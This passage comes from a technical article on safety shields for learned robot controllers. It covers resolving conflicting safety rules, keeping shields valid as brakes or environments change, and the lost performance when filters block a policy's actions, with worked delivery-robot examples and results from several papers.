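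The engineer then needs to know which rules cause the conflict. A simple program can find them by removing the rules one at a time, putting a rule back only if the conflict disappears without it. With 20 rules, this takes 20 checks. The result is a minimal conflicting subset, meaning that removing any rule from it would end the conflict. For a robot at S under rules 1, 2 and 3, the subset contains all three, so checking the rules in pairs would not have revealed the conflict. For a robot at A, it contains only rules 1 and 2.

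For barrier conditions, Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers*, base an exact test on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. Write every condition as an upper limit, so that the trolley's becomes $-u\le-1.1$. The conditions conflict exactly when some non-negative weighted sum of them cancels out the action and leaves a contradiction. In this case, adding the two conditions is enough:

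$$u+(-u)\ \le\ 1.0-1.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 0\le-0.1$$

The conditions with non-zero weights conflict among themselves, which tells the engineer where to look.

Sometimes a robot can postpone the event that triggers a rule. Before a robot in the warehouse picks up a load, Wu and colleagues' filter works out which rules the load would activate and delays the pickup until each has a safety margin. Removing this check raised the share of episodes with a violation from 22% to 74% for the original team and from 40% to 96% for unfamiliar combinations of robots and loads. However, the check considers each new rule separately, so it can miss a conflict between them. It also doesn't help with hazards that the robot doesn't trigger, such as a spill.

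### Choosing how a rule gives way

If a conflict occurs anyway, the filter still has to choose an action. In the trolley example, the policy proposes 1.8 metres per second, and the outcome depends on how the filter resolves the conflict.

| Method | Speed | Above the stair limit of 1.0 by | Below the trolley limit of 1.1 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, equal weights | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Slack, stairs weighted 9 to 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
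| Priority to the stairs | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Priority to the trolley | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drop the trolley rule | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Drop the stair rule | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

Slack variables let the filter break a condition but penalize the violation. The filter adds a slack variable $\delta_i\ge0$ to each limit and a large penalty on $\delta_i^2$ to the quantity it minimizes. The program then always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the solution may not be safe. With equal weights, the robot breaks both conditions slightly and loses both guarantees, even though a speed of 1.0 would have broken only one. Rousseas and colleagues make the same criticism of slack variables in general, which can slightly violate many rules instead of keeping as many as possible.

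A priority order prevents a minor rule from weakening a major one. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, define the prioritized intersection of two sets of actions as the members of the first set that violate the second least:

$$Z_1\triangleleft Z_2=\arg\min_{z\in Z_1}V_{Z_2}(z)$$

Here $V_{Z_2}(z)$ is zero if $z$ satisfies the second rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. When the rules are compatible, the result is their ordinary intersection, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. When they conflict, the top rule holds and only the lower one loses its guarantee. Repeating the operation handles longer lists. Arnström and Garofalo's solver resolved six levels of conflicting constraints in real time in a driving task.

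Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, tested two goals in both priority orders on a real seven-joint robot arm. One goal was to limit the arm's kinetic energy, and the other was to preserve how the handle responds when a person pushes it. The researchers simulated the pushing with an oscillating force of up to 25 newtons. When the energy limit ranked higher, the arm never exceeded it, but the handle did not respond as the designers intended. When the handle's response ranked higher, the arm exceeded the energy limit. Collision avoidance and joint limits ranked above both goals in every test. These strict rules must be compatible with one another because the method cannot relax them.

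A filter can also drop a rule until the conflict ends. Finding the largest set of compatible rules is computationally hard in general, so Rousseas and colleagues use the weights from a linear program to guess which rules to drop and which to restore. They simulated a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 seconds among 100 forbidden zones, half of which moved at twice the robot's maximum speed along either axis. The table gives results from 50 random layouts.

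| Method | Zones dropped, average | Zones dropped, worst moment | Longest computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their faster method | 2.1% | 14% | 0.050 s |
| Their more thorough method | 2.0% | 15% | 0.067–0.075 s |
| Standard method with slack variables | 2.2% | 29% | 0.175 s |
| Earlier heuristic | 13.6% | 51% | 0.091 s |

The new methods are only slightly better than the standard one on average, but their worst moments are much less severe. The robot still ignored about two zones at a typical moment. Dropping a rule also removes any limit on how badly the robot can break it. If the filter drops the stair rule, the robot drives towards the stairs at the full 1.8 metres per second, even though 1.1 would have satisfied the trolley rule.

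At A, the robot has only two moves. Giving rule 1 priority sends it to S, and giving rule 2 priority sends it to B. Returning to S always breaks rule 2, but moving to B breaks rule 1 only if the robot slides into X, which might happen on 2% of crossings. A program that chooses the least violation, by minimizing the expected number of broken rules, would then send the robot towards the stairs. To prevent this, the engineer has to count a fall as more than 50 times as bad as a return to S.

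### Combining permissions and refusals

Access-control software for files or services has standard ways of combining rules. Each rule returns "permit" or "deny", and a policy-combining rule decides between them. Under deny-overrides, a single "deny" blocks the action. A formal shield does the same when it keeps only the actions that every rule allows. This never weakens a rule, but at A it blocks both moves and leaves the robot with no allowed action. Deny-overrides works well where blocking an action is harmless, as it usually is when someone asks to open a file.

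The common alternatives to a prioritized intersection do worse. Permit-overrides allows an action if any rule permits it. Rule 2 permits the move to B, so the policy still goes to B despite rule 1. First-applicable uses only the first rule in the list that applies. If rule 1 comes first, it correctly sends the robot from A to S. But rule 1 applies everywhere, so rule 2 never takes effect, even at C, where moving to D would satisfy both rules. A prioritized intersection avoids this because it applies the lower rule whenever the higher one leaves a choice.

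### Who should set the priorities

Ranking safety rules requires a judgement about harm. Luo and colleagues rank avoiding collisions above avoiding excess energy because a collision can injure someone at once, while a brief excess of energy may be tolerable. Arnström and Garofalo suggest that a self-driving car should avoid collisions first, stay on the road second and obey the speed limit third. In the experiment by Rousseas and colleagues, reaching the goal on time was a strict rule, while the rule against entering forbidden zones could be relaxed. That order may suit zones that are merely undesirable, but it would be indefensible if the zone were an open stairwell.

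The people who write the rules are often poorly placed to rank them. The building's safety officer might have written the stairwell rule and the warehouse manager the loading rule, and each would have reason to put their own first. Someone responsible for both hazards should rank the rules, with advice from the people exposed to them. This must happen before the rules go live, because there is no time to consult anyone once a robot is at A. The ranking should not be left to the policy, because it was trained to pursue reward and may never have encountered either hazard.

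A fixed ranking can also be wrong in some situations. Returning to S does little harm if the other robots there can wait, but it could injure a person bending over a crate in the robot's path. The ranking may therefore need its own conditions, which need the same testing as any other rule. It also makes sense for the shield to report every time it overrides a rule, since each case is a breach of a safety rule and may mean the rules need rewriting.

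### Why stopping is not always safe

Many designers have the machine stop whenever safety rules conflict. This works if the machine stays put when its action is zero, it starts out safe, and the hazards don't move. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) contrasts its model, in which zero velocity is always an option, with earlier work in which a target moves on its own and the optimization program needs slack in its constraints to have a solution.

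In the trolley example, the trolley comes within half a metre of the robot after 0.27 seconds if the robot stops. If the robot keeps moving as fast as the stair rule allows, this takes 0.55 seconds, which gives the trolley's driver twice as long to react. In warehouse simulations by Wu and colleagues, the robot was not moving towards the other party at the start of 56% to 68% of violations, so stopping could not have prevented most of them.

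Some machines can't stop. An aeroplane has to keep flying, and the delivery robot has to move at every step. For such machines, the engineer can look for a holding pattern that satisfies every rule. The delivery robot could move back and forth between E and F and satisfy rules 1, 2 and 3 indefinitely. But it can't get there from S once the cleaners have closed D, so with each new rule the engineer has to check that the robot can still reach its holding pattern.

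## Keeping the shield valid when the machine or its surroundings change

A shield can fail even when its rule hasn't changed, because worn parts, different loads or alterations to the building can make its model inaccurate. For example, the delivery robot's old map still shows the stairwell cover in place.

Worn brakes cause the same failure in continuous motion. A vehicle with mass $m$, speed $v$ and maximum braking force $F$ needs a distance of

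$$\frac{mv^2}{2F}$$

to stop. Suppose the delivery robot has a mass of 1 kilogram, a speed of 2 metres per second and a braking force of 2 newtons. Its stopping distance is 1.0 metre, so a shield that intervenes as late as possible lets it keep its speed until it is 1.0 metre from an obstacle. If wear halves the braking force, the robot needs 2.0 metres. The old shield still waits until 1.0 metre, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. A load that doubles the robot's mass has the same effect.

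### Updating the shield without changing the policy

In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with a position, speed and heading. The policy controls the driving force and turn rate. It has 150 steps to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles, whose positions and sizes vary between episodes. The shield has one barrier function per obstacle, equal to the distance to the obstacle's edge minus the stopping distance.

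The researchers searched over 100 training configurations, kept the best five and used each to train one policy for two million steps with the shield in place. During training, the maximum braking and accelerating forces were both 2 and the vehicle's mass was 1. They then varied each force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. At a given speed, the stopping distance is four times as long with the weakest brakes as in training, and 60% longer with the heaviest vehicle. They ran each policy for 100 episodes in each of four scenarios at every setting.

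| Shield | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old parameters | Unchanged | Collisions, mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle |
| New parameters | Unchanged | No collisions at any setting |
| New parameters | Fine-tuned for 200,000 steps | Better performance with strong acceleration, little difference elsewhere |
| New parameters | Retrained from scratch for 2 million steps | Better performance with strong acceleration, little difference elsewhere |

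The updated shield intervened more often when the vehicle's brakes were weak. With strong brakes, it restricted the policy less, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. But the number of interventions did not reliably indicate performance. A lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration led to more interventions, yet the vehicle performed as well as before or better.

Stolz and colleagues attribute the small benefit of retraining partly to the simplicity of the task. They expect larger effects in more complex systems and for controllers that operate closer to their limits.

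The absence of collisions is less surprising, because the shield received the exact new parameters from the simulator. The framework is the practical contribution. It links the shield to the machine's other engineering models, so changing the braking force in one of them updates the shield automatically. This prevents an engineer from redesigning the brakes and forgetting to update the shield. But the framework does not detect wear, so someone still has to measure the new force. Each setting also stayed fixed throughout its episodes, so no vehicle lost braking power while approaching an obstacle.

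### Proofs with parameters filled in from data

If nobody knows the new braking force, the shield has to work with an estimate. Feng, Zhu and colleagues prove safety in advance for a range of possible machines in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025). An expert writes a model with unknown quantities and bounds on them, then uses a theorem prover to show that the controller is safe whenever the bounds are correct. During operation, noisy measurements tighten the bounds, and the shield becomes less restrictive without a new proof.

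Suppose the engineer knows only that the delivery robot can brake at 1.0 m/s² or more. At 2 metres per second, the shield has to allow 2.0 metres for stopping. The robot then takes $n$ independent measurements of its full braking rate, with an average of $\bar b$ and normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The true rate is at least

$$\bar b-\frac{z_\varepsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

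except with probability $\varepsilon$, where $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75 for a one-in-a-million chance of error. With 100 measurements, an average of 1.8 and a $\sigma$ of 0.2, the new bound is 1.705 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to 1.17 metres.

Each estimate uses up part of a fixed safety budget, and once the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing. The program must choose and weight the measurements without access to their values. Otherwise, it could keep only the best braking tests and overestimate how well the brakes work. If the real environment fits the model, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget.

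Feng and colleagues tested agents trained with these shields. The table gives the average return after training, where higher is better. The fixed shield used the same proof but never updated its bounds.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
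| Train on varied tracks, smooth slopes and noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The shielded agents never crashed, while the unshielded ones crashed an average of 94 to 987 times during training. Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time. In the bridge task, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could not learn the task.

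The method requires an expert who can write the model and prove it safe. Of the 32 proofs needed for these tasks, the theorem prover completed 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

The bounds can only tighten, which is a more serious limitation for worn brakes. The method suits a robot whose braking rate is unknown but constant. If the rate falls to 1.0 m/s² after the shield has learned a bound of 1.705, the shield keeps using 1.705 and the proof no longer applies. The engineer would have to include wear in the model or periodically discard the old measurements and return to the cautious bound.

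### Transition probabilities learned during use

The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a complete list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts how often each transition occurs. After a set number of episodes, it converts the counts into a range for each probability and recomputes the risk of every action. A robust shield uses the worst probabilities in the ranges, and an optimistic one uses the best.

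One version calculates the ranges with Hoeffding's inequality. After $n$ observations, the range extends on each side of the observed frequency by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true probability. If the delivery robots fell on 20 of 1,000 crossings and $\delta$ is 5%, the estimate is 2% with a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The true risk could be as high as 6.3%, so with a 5% threshold a robust shield blocks the crossing and an optimistic one allows it. If the frequency stayed at 2%, the robust shield would need about 2,050 crossings, including about 41 falls, before it reopened the corridor.

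This version guarantees, with a stated confidence, that all the ranges contain the true probabilities. The other two versions guarantee accuracy only as the number of observations grows without limit. The agent is not fully protected while it learns. On 5% of steps, it picks a random action even if the shield has blocked it, because it might otherwise never discover that a blocked action is safe.

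The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 repetitions of each. In one task, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive one. A shield given the true probabilities was about as safe, at 4.5%, but the agent earned more than twice as much reward with it as with the adaptive shield.

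Updating the shield more often did not always help. When the researchers updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the unsafe share in the gravity task fell to zero, but most of the useful behaviour also disappeared, and the average reward dropped from 8.3 to −2.3. In a task where an ant had to get past a predator, the unsafe share rose from 4.5% to 9.7%.

The method assumes that the environment does not change, and it never discards old counts. Suppose the chance of a slide at B rises from 0.5% to 5% after 1,000 crossings. The next 100 crossings would include about five falls, but the estimate would rise only to 0.9%. Counting only recent crossings would make the shield respond faster but would widen the ranges. The method also cannot add a transition that is missing from its list, such as the slide from B to X on the old map.

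### Repairing the specification

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* deals with changes in which events are possible. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a form of temporal logic in which a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must keep if those assumptions hold.

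The main example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee says that the pump must run after the water gets high, and another says that it must stay off after methane appears, because it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the repair works as follows:

1. A checker detects the broken assumption and pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. Here, it removes the assumption that the two hazards never coincide.
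3. A second program checks whether the system can still keep every guarantee. Here it cannot, so the program produces an example of how the environment could force a violation.
4. The learning program uses the example to weaken the guarantees. The pump now has to run after high water only if there was no methane.
5. The second program builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

The paper proves that the new assumptions fit the observed events and that the system can keep the new guarantees whenever those assumptions hold. It also proves that the new specification accepts every behaviour the old one did, so the new shield may protect less. In the mine, the repaired shield provides less protection against flooding because the researchers judged an explosion to be worse. The people responsible should make this judgement in advance, as with the ranking of conflicting rules.

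The researchers trained policies while the original assumption held, then tested them in a mine where that assumption could fail. The table shows the results. A fixed controller always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a shield lets the policy save energy when several choices are safe.

| System | Runs that kept the repaired guarantees | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
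| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Policy without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Policy with the original shield | 0% | −747 |
| Policy with the self-repairing shield | 100% | −765 |

When the two guarantees conflicted, the original shield allowed whatever action the policy chose, so the pump sometimes ran after methane had appeared. The self-repairing shield prevented this with only a small loss of reward. However, its perfect score was measured against the repaired guarantees, which did not count high water as a failure when methane was the reason it had not been pumped out.

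The second test used the submarine game Seaquest. The shield's model assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but during the test the rate doubled once the supply fell to 48 units. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield and in none with the self-repairing one, because the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to reach some of the deeper divers. The average score with the self-repairing shield was 59, compared with 76 for a shield built for the faster rate in advance.

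This approach needs a finite model with discrete states and a machine that can safely pause. Repeated repairs can be slow for large specifications.

### How a change is noticed

A checker can detect a broken assumption only if someone has written it down and the sensors can observe it. Even then, observation can never disprove a liveness assumption, which says that something will eventually happen. To guarantee that high water would always clear eventually, the researchers had to assume that methane would repeatedly disappear for at least two steps at a time. However long the methane stays, the checker can only issue a warning, because the methane could still disappear later.

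The robot can check its brakes by comparing the deceleration its model predicts with the deceleration it measures. For a mass of 1 kilogram and a braking force of 2 newtons, the model predicts 2 m/s². A measurement of 1 m/s² shows that the brakes have weakened or the mass has doubled, and either way the robot needs a longer stopping distance. But a robot that brakes gently all day never tests its full braking force. A hard stop in an empty area before each shift would reveal the problem more safely than an emergency would.

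Statistical monitors can detect less obvious changes, but their alarm rates depend on where the system starts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested two monitors after a change in the environment had invalidated a barrier function. From the starting state that produced the most alarms, one monitor raised an alarm in 100% of runs and the other in 81.5%.

### The danger between the change and the update

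A correct update to the shield can still come too late. Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 2 metres per second, 2.5 metres from an obstacle, when its braking force falls to 1 newton. It now needs 2.0 metres to stop, so it has 0.5 metres to spare and covers that in 0.25 seconds. If detecting the change and updating the shield take longer than this, the robot will hit the obstacle. If it was 1.5 metres away when the brakes weakened, braking could not prevent the collision, even if the shield updated instantly.

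In the Seaquest test, oxygen use doubled while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface from any depth. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. This takes 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate, and 48 units remained when the rate changed. If the rate had doubled at 40 units instead, a submarine at the bottom would have run out of oxygen after 20 steps, before reaching the surface. The original shield would have allowed the submarine to be at the bottom with 40 units, because surfacing took only 23 units at the old rate.

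One solution is to design the shield to allow for the possible change. If the robot's brakes can lose at most 5% of their force between inspections, a shield that assumes a braking force of 1.9 newtons instead of 2 stays valid until the next inspection, and the stopping distance it allows for rises only from 1.0 to 1.05 metres. More frequent inspections therefore allow a less cautious shield. To cover a sudden loss of half the braking force, the shield would have to allow 2.0 metres at all times.

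*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a system needs a trusted backup and a condition for switching to it, in addition to an alarm. It also recommends reporting the maximum delay. For the delivery robot, the backup could be a lower speed limit. At 1.4 metres per second, even the weakened brakes can stop the robot in about 1.0 metre, so it can keep working while someone measures the new braking force. It still needs enough room to slow to that speed.

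A system can also become more cautious before a change arrives. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a learned model to forecast how far driving conditions will shift, and divides the forecast shift by the largest one from which the policy has reliably recovered. If this ratio $\rho$ is above 1, the shield lowers its risk threshold from $\tau_0$ to

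$$\tau=\tau_0-\lambda(\rho-1)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly it reacts. In a simulated motorway merge where the traffic conditions changed often, this reduced violations mainly in the short periods around each change. The policies in that test were still learning, so they could recover by adapting. A finished policy does not adapt, so its operator would have to compare the forecast with how quickly the shield can update.

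## Why a policy does worse when its actions are blocked

A shield with a correct rule and an up-to-date model can still leave a robot unable to do its job. Under rule 1, "never enter X", the delivery robot keeps going back and forth between S and A and never delivers a parcel.

### The cost of the rule and the cost of not having learned it

Part of the loss comes from the rule itself. The corridor used to give a return of 0.729, but the best route under rule 1 is the detour, which gives 0.590, so every robot that obeys the rule loses at least 0.139. The rest arises because the policy finished training before the rule existed. The shielded robot gets a return of 0, which is 0.590 less than it could get safely.

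Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of the original policy, $J(\tilde\pi)$ its return with the shield, and $J^*_{\text{safe}}$ the highest return that any policy can earn while keeping the rule. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)=\bigl(J(\pi)-J^*_{\text{safe}}\bigr)+\bigl(J^*_{\text{safe}}-J(\tilde\pi)\bigr)$$

Only changing the rule or the building can avoid the first part of the loss. The second part depends on the policy and makes up about four-fifths of the delivery robot's loss.

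In principle, training can completely remove the second cause of lost reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns from whatever happens after the filter replaces its action. The paper proves that a policy that is optimal in this filtered environment, when run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The proof requires a maximally permissive filter, an environment that does not change and a start inside the safe region. A filter that blocks more than necessary adds a third cause of lost reward, because it can close safe routes too.

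The theorem does not cover a policy trained without the filter. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that such policies can keep proposing unsafe actions and make the machine oscillate as the filter overrides them.

### Outdated values and loops

Many policies choose actions by comparing estimates of future reward. From S, the delivery robot can move to A or C. During training, A was two moves from G and worth $0.9^2=0.81$, while C was four moves away and worth 0.656, so the policy learned to choose A. With the block, a robot at A has to return to S and take the detour, which takes six moves in total. A is now worth $0.9^6=0.531$, so C is the better choice.

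The policy makes its mistake at S, where the shield allows both moves. A better fallback at A would not help, because A has only one allowed move. A policy still learning would lower its estimate for A after some fruitless trips, but a policy whose training has ended keeps the old value of 0.81.

Some randomness in the policy's choices would eventually break the loop. Suppose the policy chooses C 5% of the time and then completes the detour. On average, it first makes $0.95/0.05=19$ trips to A, which waste 38 moves before a delivery that takes five. Its return is 0.128, less than a quarter of the return from taking the detour immediately.

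A continuous system can get stuck in a similar way. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car whose learned policy proposed four parking manoeuvres at once. One filter followed only the manoeuvre that the policy rated most likely. When a wall blocked that route, the car never collided in 50 runs, but it never parked either. With a filter that considered all four manoeuvres and looked two seconds ahead, the car parked every time.

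The average return was 528 without obstacles, 366 with the second filter and 213 with the first. At least 153 of the 315 points lost with the first filter were therefore avoidable without changing the policy. How far ahead the filter looked also mattered. In a layout without the wall, the first filter failed in all 50 runs with a one-second lookahead and succeeded in all 50 with two seconds.

### Poorly ranked alternatives

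An action mask can turn a rarely chosen action into the policy's main choice. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the shield blocks the first. During training, it hardly mattered which of the other two ranked higher, because the policy seldom chose either. After the block, rescaling raises their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, so the policy usually picks the second action, even if the third is much better.

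Training can also push down the probability of a useful action. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied agents that trained without masks in games where most actions are usually impossible. Whenever an impossible action fails, training makes it less likely. The network uses the same parameters for many states, so the action also becomes less likely in states where it is possible and necessary. Under stated conditions, they prove that its probability in such a state is at most

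$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the total downward pressure that carries over from other states before the agent first gets there. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending while standing on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

Zabounidis and colleagues did not test newly blocked actions, but the same process could lower the probability of the alternative that a policy needs once a new rule blocks an action. An action's low probability is therefore weak evidence that the action is bad.

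### How much reward interventions can cost

A result known as the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, makes it possible to calculate the loss from interventions. For a shield that replaces actions, it gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)=\frac{p\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $p$ is the share of steps with an intervention, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. $\Delta$ is the average value lost per intervention, which is what the original policy would go on to earn after the proposed action minus what it would earn after the replacement. The formula assumes both policies face the same environment and rewards.

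In the delivery robot example, suppose the stairwell cover is on but rule 1 is still in force. At A, moving to B is worth 0.81 and returning to S is worth 0.656, so each intervention reduces the value by $\Delta = 0.154$. The shield intervenes on every second move, which makes $p$ about 0.474. The loss is $0.474\times0.154/0.1$, or about 0.729, which is the robot's entire return. The loss from each intervention looks small because $\Delta$ is calculated as if the shield will not intervene again.

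Jun and Joa give an upper bound that depends on how far the filter changes the policy's probabilities:

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}$$

In this bound, $\epsilon$ is the largest difference, across all states, between the value of an action and the policy's average value in that state. $\delta$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and original policies in any state, which measures how much their action distributions differ. The bound assumes $\delta$ is finite. With an action mask, $\delta=-\ln z$, where $z$ is the smallest total probability that the original policy gives to the allowed actions in any state.

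The delivery robot's policy gives the move from A to S a probability of 0, so $\delta$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss. If that probability were 5%, $\delta$ would be 3.0. With $\epsilon$ at about 0.17, the bound would then allow a loss of about 38, although the robot can lose at most about 0.7. The bound is more informative when the filter makes small corrections than when a hazard blocks the route the policy usually takes.

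Limiting the lost value gives a tighter guarantee than limiting the change in actions. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) derives both kinds of bound for a teacher that takes over from a learner. The bound based on value grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the bound based on actions grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, these factors are 10 and 100.

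### Interventions that lead to unfamiliar states

An intervention can also move the robot into states its training hardly covered. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the states a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. If the delivery robot rarely visited D, E and F during training, it might turn back there even after the shield has sent it to C.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of intervening on robot arms whose policies imitated human demonstrations. A barrier-function filter pushed the arm away from moving objects. The paper's own filter kept the arm on its planned path and only slowed or stopped it. The table shows how often the arm completed its task, whether or not it stayed safe.

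| Filter | Three simulated tasks, average | Sorting blocks beside a person, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 70% | 77% |
| Barrier function | 4% | 43% |
| Braking along the path | 69–72% | 80% |

With the filter off, the real arm broke its safety rule in every run. The barrier function often pushed the arm into positions that were not in the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble recovering. Braking avoided this problem because the policy's inputs did not include an explicit velocity, so they still resembled the demonstrations when the arm slowed or stopped.

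Braking works well when the obstacle is a person who will soon move away, but a robot that only brakes will stay stopped indefinitely in front of a fixed hazard such as a stairwell. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

### InteR-VLA: training on more than one way to do the task

When a hazard permanently blocks the usual path, the policy must be able to finish the task from positions off that path. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) present InteR-VLA, a method that prepares policies for this by varying their training demonstrations. They tested it on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the shortest path in every run.

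For each task, the researchers trained each model on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more that were all nominal, all diverse or all avoidance. In the nominal demonstrations, the arm went straight to its goal, and any obstacles were out of the way. In the diverse ones, it followed curved or offset paths with no obstacles present. In the avoidance ones, it went over or around an obstacle that blocked its path. The researchers added a barrier-function filter only after training. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

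| Extra demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nominal | On | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Diverse | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance | On | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Without the filter, the nominally trained models collided in every run but still completed the task in 30% to 70% of runs. The filter prevented all the collisions, but π0.5's success rate fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. GR00T N1.5's success rate fell only on the drawer task, from 70% to 40%.

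The diverse demonstrations matter most for hazards discovered late, because they can be recorded before anyone knows about the hazard. They still have to be part of the original training, since adding them later would require retraining the policy.

Huang and colleagues also changed the obstacle's size, type or location. In each case, diverse and avoidance training beat nominal training by at least 20 percentage points with the filter on. In harder tests with π0.5, they either put two obstacles in the way of the sponge or put an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object in front of the drawer. Policies given diverse or avoidance training succeeded in at least 55% of runs, compared with 0% and 5% for policies given nominal training.

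Further tests examined where the benefit came from:

- **Fewer demonstrations:** With only 50 extra sponge demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of runs after avoidance training and 50% after diverse training, compared with 5% after nominal training.
- **More ways round:** With the number of demonstrations fixed, success on the sponge task rose as they covered one, two and then three ways of avoiding the obstacle.
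- **Transfer between tasks:** π0.5 closed the drawer in 65% of runs after training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 nominal ones with the drawer. With nominal demonstrations alone, it succeeded in 5%.
- **No filter:** On the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after diverse training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, there were no collisions.

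The paper's theoretical argument concerns how well the training data cover the states that the filtered robot visits. Let $p_0$, $p_\nu$ and $p_{\mathbb S}$ be the distributions of states in the nominal demonstrations, in the extra ones and in filtered use. If a share $\beta$ of the data comes from the extra demonstrations, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{mix}},p_{\mathbb S})\le(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S})+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb S})$$

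where TV is the total variation distance between two distributions. The extra data therefore improve coverage whenever they are closer to filtered use than the nominal data are. An engineer can't check this in advance, because $p_{\mathbb S}$ depends on the policy, the filter and the hazard. Better coverage also does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task.

### Policies that depend on their filter

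A policy trained with the filter in place can have the opposite problem and become dangerous when someone relaxes or removes the filter. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated teams of three robots behind a barrier-function filter and then switched the filter off. The table shows the share of 300 episodes that included a collision.

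| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2% |

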